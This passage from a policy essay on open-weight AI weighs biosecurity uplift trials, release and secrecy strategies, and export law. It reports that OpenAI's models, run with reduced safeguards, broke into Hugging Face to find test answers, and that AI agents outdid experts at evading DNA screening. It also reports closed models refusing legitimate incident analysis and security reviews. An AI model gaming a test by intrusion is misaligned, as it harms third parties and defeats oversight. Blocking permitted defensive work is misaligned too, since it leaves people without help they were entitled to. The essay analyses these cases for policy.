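4. Measure what the open model adds.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition, for example by screening DNA orders more strictly.
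6. State the assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve.

The defences in step 3 may be weaker than they look. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents have outperformed the typical human expert on a test of evading DNA screening.

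Early work on step 4 often lacked a baseline. In 2023, researchers at MIT looked at what a malicious user could learn about pandemic viruses from an open model, and they recommended against letting the weights of such models spread. They had not checked what the same user could learn from the internet. Two studies in 2024 made that comparison. RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. OpenAI tested 100 participants and found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, too small to distinguish from chance. LeCun cited RAND's result in a January 2024 interview with TIME as proof that language models don't help people to make biological weapons. RAND's result was reasonable evidence about the models of the time, but those models are now long out of date.

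The newer trials have had mixed results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI models from mid-2025 were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had no AI. The study was only partly randomized, but the effect was large.

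*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory, where 153 beginners spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 trying to learn harmless versions of the steps for building a virus. They had no teacher. A randomly chosen half could use AI and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, but both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Because only nine people finished, the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubles a beginner's chances of finishing, or that it lowers them.

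One explanation is that hands-on skill can't come from a chatbot. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests another, based on the participants' notebooks and chat records: bad advice from the models may have caused some of the failures. One task required people to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them together. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom 12 completed the task. The notebooks show that only 29 had used the right pieces and method. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%, though nobody can tell whether the people who used the wrong pieces would have failed at the bench anyway. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes in that advice, so the null result from 2025 gives little reassurance about a model released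 today.

These trials compared AI with the internet, and their participants mostly used closed models. The marginal risk of an open model also depends on how much more it would help a criminal than the closed models they could use instead. Nearly 90% of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. If closed models are that easy to misuse, an open model adds less risk, but it would add more if the developers of closed models tightened their safeguards.

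Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI deliberately trained it to carry out malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* The company concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than existing models, open or closed, and released it. This was a better test than most developers attempt, because it measured the risk from the model as a criminal might alter it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

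Petropoulos and colleagues call the standard a moving target because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every new model were 10% more dangerous than the last, each could pass as a small addition, but the tenth would be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original baseline.

### When closed models refused to help

The other half of the third premise is that open models help defenders. The clearest case comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems and took internal data and passwords. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. This meant submitting the intruder's actual commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran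 GLM-5.2, an open model, on the company's own machines. They worked through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days, without sending any of the stolen passwords to an outside company.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was its own models, not a criminal with an open model. It had been testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards, and they had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. An open-weight model had therefore helped clean up an attack caused by a closed developer. The incident doesn't show that closed models are more dangerous, since anyone can run an open-weight model without safeguards at any time. Uren expects open-weight models to be capable of a similar attack before long.

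Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. OpenAI has since admitted the company to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access, which could prevent some of these refusals. But a company has to arrange such access before an attack, and it would still have to send its passwords to someone else to use a hosted model. Andrew Ng describes a milder case in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. Two closed models refused to finish a security review of his team's own software, so the team used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng campaigns for open models, but the refusals he describes match Hugging Face's experience.

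### Good AI against bad AI

LeCun told TIME that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants. Whoever controls the assistants would then control what people read, and he thinks the world's languages and cultures are too varied for a few companies on the American west coast to serve. He compared the assistants to Wikipedia, which works because people everywhere write it, and to the press, which needs to be diverse in a democracy.

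Open weights let a ministry or a newspaper retrain a published model in its own language and to its own standards, without asking the developer what counts as acceptable. But Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to do little to reduce concentration in the chip market, where a handful of companies supply everyone.

TIME's interviewer asked LeCun what would happen if attack proved stronger than defence. He cited the RAND study, then granted that "future systems are a different story". For those, he wants the technology to spread as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". After that, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI", just as police and armies deal with violent people now.

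This reply has a gap. Publishing a model gives it to good and bad actors on the same day, so the good ones have to stay ahead by having more people, more computing power and the law on their side, rather than a better model. Police rely on the same kinds of advantage, but they usually have far more force than criminals do.

Yoshua Bengio and Elizabeth Seger's group have both objected that attack can be easier than defence. Whether it is depends on the kind of attack. In hacking, a defender has to close every way in because an intruder needs only one, but software fixes spread quickly, so LeCun's hope is plausible there. It is much less plausible for an engineered virus. Good AI might design a vaccine within days, but testing and manufacturing it would still take time, however many well-meaning people used the same model.

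### Who pays for the next model

Linus Torvalds began Linux in 1991 as a student with a home computer. Companies now pay many of the people who work on it, but no one company could end it by leaving, because the others have the code and can carry on.

A frontier model can't begin that way. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the start-up spent four weeks on one late stage of training Beam, its first open-weight model, using about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If all the chips ran throughout, they used about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $28 million at an assumed price of $4 an hour. That excludes the earlier training on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and code. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are closer in spirit to Linux, because the team published the training data and code along with the weights. But they have less than a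 hundredth of GLM-5.2's parameters, and the team did not try to match the best models of even that size.

Open-weight models near the frontier therefore exist only as long as someone with a lot of money wants to give them away. Meta wavered on doing so in 2025. Chinese companies have published theirs partly to win acceptance abroad. In a November 2025 interview that Uren quotes, Zixuan Li of Z.ai said the company had to be open "right now" for people to use its models. A company that has won its customers might no longer need to be open. Uren reported in July 2026 that the Chinese government was considering export controls on new open-weight models.

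If a funder stops paying for new open models, users keep the ones they have already downloaded. No company or government can take the files back, which makes flaws hard to repair but protects users here. They can go on adapting these models for years, but they can't build successors, so if the closed companies keep improving their models, those companies will slowly regain the power that open weights had spread.

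## What each comparison advises on release and secrecy

A company that has trained a powerful model has to decide whether to publish its weights, whether to publish the research behind it, and how hard to guard any weights it keeps. People arguing about "openness" often treat these as a single decision, although companies regularly publish some things and withhold others. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's large language models, but it has kept the weights of its strongest models private. Many developers of open-weight models publish the weights but not the training data.

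On weights, the two comparisons give opposite advice. Nobody should publish something like plutonium, and everybody gains from another Linux.

The nuclear comparison gives a reason to withhold research that makes training cheaper, but not much reason to withhold other research. If weights are like fissile material, this other research is like bomb design. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed a bomb from public sources, so hiding such research would gain little. Research that makes training cheaper is more like a better centrifuge design. Pakistan enriched uranium for its bomb with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s. The Linux comparison favours publishing all AI research.

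Under the nuclear comparison, protecting a model's weights from theft requires tighter security than the Manhattan Project had, because a thief who copies the weights has the finished product, while a spy who stole a bomb design still needed plutonium. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to attack weights and describes five levels of protection. Only the highest level would stop most attacks by the most capable states. The Linux comparison offers no guidance on theft, because anyone can download Linux for free.

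Linux developers do sometimes keep security flaws secret while they prepare a fix. The makers of different versions of Linux can discuss a flaw on a private mailing list for up to 14 days. A short delay before publication is therefore compatible with either comparison.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can choose something between open and closed. It can use a model only inside the company, let a few vetted partners use it through a service, sell monitored access to the public, or send the weights to approved researchers under a contract. Weights shared with researchers can easily leak to the public. Meta offered the first Llama weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked them within about a week.

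In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argue that developers should not open-source the riskiest models, "at least not initially". That phrase leaves room for staged release, in which a few vetted users get access first and more people later. Three companies have tried versions of this approach.

OpenAI first tried a staged release with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. Fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and abuse, the company published a version less than a tenth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By August, two recent Brown University graduates had built and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing time.

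OpenAI then stopped publishing the weights of its main language models. It sold access to GPT-3 in 2020, and in 2023 it would not disclose even the size of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, had written in a 2016 email that the organisation should become less open as it got closer to its goal. After DeepSeek's R1 drew huge attention in January 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. The company released the gpt-oss models that August. State of AI, a site run by investors, notes that they were OpenAI's first open-weight models since GPT-2 and reasoned nearly as well as o4-mini, one of the company's smaller products.

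A year later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 with a warning. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports him saying that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Both positions follow from a consistent safety policy of publishing only what others already have. The policy also costs OpenAI little in sales of its best models, since gpt-oss competed mostly with models that were already free.

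Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 and has not published its weights. Anthropic and OpenAI still require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 only briefly. Axios reports that selected security partners used the model in controlled environments while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. It published the weights after two weeks, though it had acknowledged that it would then lose control of how people used or changed them.

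### What a delay buys

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by only a few months, so withholding a model mainly gives defenders time to fix flaws. Less than five months passed between the limited release of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Defenders found thousands of flaws in that time, but a flaw stays open until someone writes a patch and the owners of the affected machines install it. Some of the known flaws were probably still open when GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download.

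R Street's *Model Panic*, from a free-market think tank, argues that limiting access to one company's model may control only who can use a capability easily. The arrival of GLM-5.3 gives this view some support. Still, money and staff for the volunteers who maintain important software would speed up repairs and make any given delay more useful. Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent flaws in a browser, but far too short to fix thousands of flaws or develop a vaccine.

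Z.ai also set the length of its delay before its tests had finished, and its announcement gave a release date without saying what results would have changed it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes using a risk assessment to decide how open each model should be. Under such a scheme, bad results could have postponed or stopped the release of GLM-5.3.

### What secrecy did for the bomb

Secrecy had mixed results in the Manhattan Project, which people who want AI research kept secret often cite. Early in 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who feared a German bomb, asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its measurements anyway. American physicists began to hold papers back in 1940. According to Hatz's summary of Katja Grace's 2015 study of Szilard, he had limited or ambiguous success. His efforts probably helped later censorship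 develop, and they made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to.

The secrecy around fission research was also a clue to its purpose. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to build one too.

Soviet spies then got inside the project. Toby Ord, whose 2022 study Hatz also reviews, concludes that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system. He argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for the research. Zaidi and Dafoe, in another study from Hatz's review, add that secrecy can harm an organisation's deliberation and the trust that rivals need to cooperate.

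Secrecy worked better against Germany, which never learned how far the Americans had got. But the Manhattan Project had wartime powers and a remote site with censored mail, whereas AI researchers change employers often and live in ordinary cities. A company can probably keep its weights secret for longer than its ideas, because a thief would have to copy a very large file without being caught, while an employee who leaves can simply remember the ideas.

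### A secret project, or rivals who can see each other

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, draws the opposite lesson from the bomb. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he argues that AI laboratories protect their work so badly that China could steal it. He worries as much about the theft of research as the theft of weights, because a better training method can bring the same gain as many times more chips. He expects the American government to bring the leading laboratories into one national project by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers in a secure facility. He thinks a healthy lead over China would then leave time to make the systems safe.

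Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reject such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They object mainly that China would try to stop the United States from building a system that might give it permanent dominance. A project of that size needs enormous data centres, so China would know about it and could attack it. A lead long enough for careful safety work would also be hard to get, because Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier since 2024. Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap is small because American laboratories leak. Leaks may partly explain the gap, but that doesn't show that a secret project would leak less than Los Alamos did.

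Hendrycks and his co-authors would rely instead on "mutual assured AI malfunction", their adaptation of Cold War deterrence. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance could spy on the project, then disrupt its training runs with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They suggest building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want strict protection to keep the weights of dangerous models from terrorists. Two of the three have since acquired interests on the open side. Schmidt has backed Reflection AI, which publishes weights, and Wang now runs AI at Meta.

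Under this proposal, a state may not know when to act. During the Cold War, each superpower was deterring a nuclear attack, which would have been obvious. Here, a state would be responding to progress inside a rival's computers. If it misjudged that progress, it could start a war over an ordinary commercial model, or strike too late, after the rival had copied the weights elsewhere. If late stages of training can improve a model as much as Z.ai says they improved GLM-5.3, some important progress will also be harder to see from outside than a new data centre.

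Aschenbrenner's plan fails if China can see the work, which deterrence requires. Deterrence also requires a laboratory to show its rivals what it is doing without revealing how, which is the same problem Daley found with inspections.

### Which comparison the law follows

Few of the main rules follow one comparison all the way.

| Rule | Treatment of open weights | Closer comparison | Status in early December 2026 |
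|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of the costliest models must guard against catastrophe before release | Nuclear | Vetoed |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Open models escape some duties, unless they pose "systemic risk" | Linux below the limit, product safety above it | Applies to general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| US NTIA report (2024) | Monitor the risks and restrict nothing yet | Linux, provisionally | Advice only |
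| US export rule (January 2025) | Published weights need no licence, but the strongest closed weights do | Nuclear for closed weights only | Not enforced |
| US AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Government should encourage open models | Linux | Official policy, now in dispute |
| US order to Anthropic (June 2026) | Covers two closed models | Nuclear | Withdrawn |
| China's draft export list (October 2026) | Leading models need a licence, which is nearly automatic for open release | Both | Consultation closed; exporters must register |

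SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Hinton supported the bill, while Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill's coverage depended only on a model's size and cost, when a smaller model might be just as dangerous. He did not veto it because he accepted the Linux comparison. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't restrict the release of weights.

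The EU AI Act exempts open models from some of the paperwork required of closed ones if they have a free licence and the developer doesn't charge for them. The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Hatz notes that the Act draws on product safety law, which may fit a downloadable model better than either comparison does. But the usual last resort in product safety is a recall, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

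American policy has changed several times. In July 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, looked for evidence that open weights add risk beyond that of existing tools. It found too little to justify restrictions and told the government to keep monitoring the risk. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further, asking the government to encourage open models. The following month Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that policymakers had been debating a ban only a year before. He opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

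By July 2026 Kratsios was accusing Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, of covertly training its models on the outputs of American ones. The Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions. Uren cites an unnamed source close to the administration who said leading laboratories or their allies lobby every few months for a ban on open-weight models. No American rule in force yet stops a company from publishing weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would let other countries take the lead in them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to pay more attention to the question and make safer open-weight models a national priority.

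A licence for weights would also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing scheme should protect speech either way. The United States tried something similar in the early 1990s, when it regulated strong encryption software as a munition. The export rules did not cover books, so supporters of one program, PGP, printed its source code as a book, and people abroad scanned the pages. The government relaxed the rules in 2000. Printing 744 billion weights would be harder, but someone could publish them online in an afternoon.

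China's draft is the most unusual mixture of restriction and openness. It would restrict the export of a model that meets any one of three conditions: it took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten, according to 荣 (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article. Models that are already public, such as Kimi K3, fall outside the rules. New open releases would get automatic licences, which officials say would take effect almost as soon as a company files, according to 谢 and 黄 (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 15 November and that exporters had to register certain transfers in the meantime. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release by 22 October, according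 to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

The draft's size limit is a poor measure of danger. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, well under half the limit, though its ranking might still bring it under the rules. The draft also bans the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restricts technology for finding software flaws. A general model can do both, so how officials classify such models may matter more than the promise of automatic licences. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, warns that without reliable tests some of these classifications may be wrong, and a model that wrongly passes will spread worldwide.

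### Export controls after publication

An export control stops goods at a border or makes the seller ask for permission. Once weights are published, people can download them across borders, and there is no single seller. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints. Before publication, a government can pressure the developer or restrict its supply of chips. Afterwards, it can pressure the large cloud companies that run copies, but not someone running one on a private server.

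The American export rule of January 2025 required a licence for closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations, but *The open weight paradox* points out that it exempted any model whose developer had published it. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to one customer in a restricted country, but not to publish them for anyone to download.

Closed models are much easier to control. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner, even one living in the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Khawam writes that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Harvard Law Review doubted that the department had the legal authority to require the licence. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that the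 controls were gone by early July.

Foreign governments and companies had nevertheless seen a service they relied on disappear overnight. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would now lean towards Chinese open-weight models. A second article from CNAS, Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), treats Beijing's later draft as a sign that China may be moving away from its long support for open weights, and considers what that would mean for countries that want control over their own AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing has made clear it can cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so.

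Countries that build on open models are therefore exposed too, but their loss would be less abrupt than that of customers of a closed service, since they would keep the models they have and lose only the successors. They might also depend on China for the technology used with the models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that Chinese companies give away the weights to sell that technology. A government that wants independence would have to keep its own copies of the models, run them on machines it controls and train people to adapt them, preferably before any new export rule takes effect.
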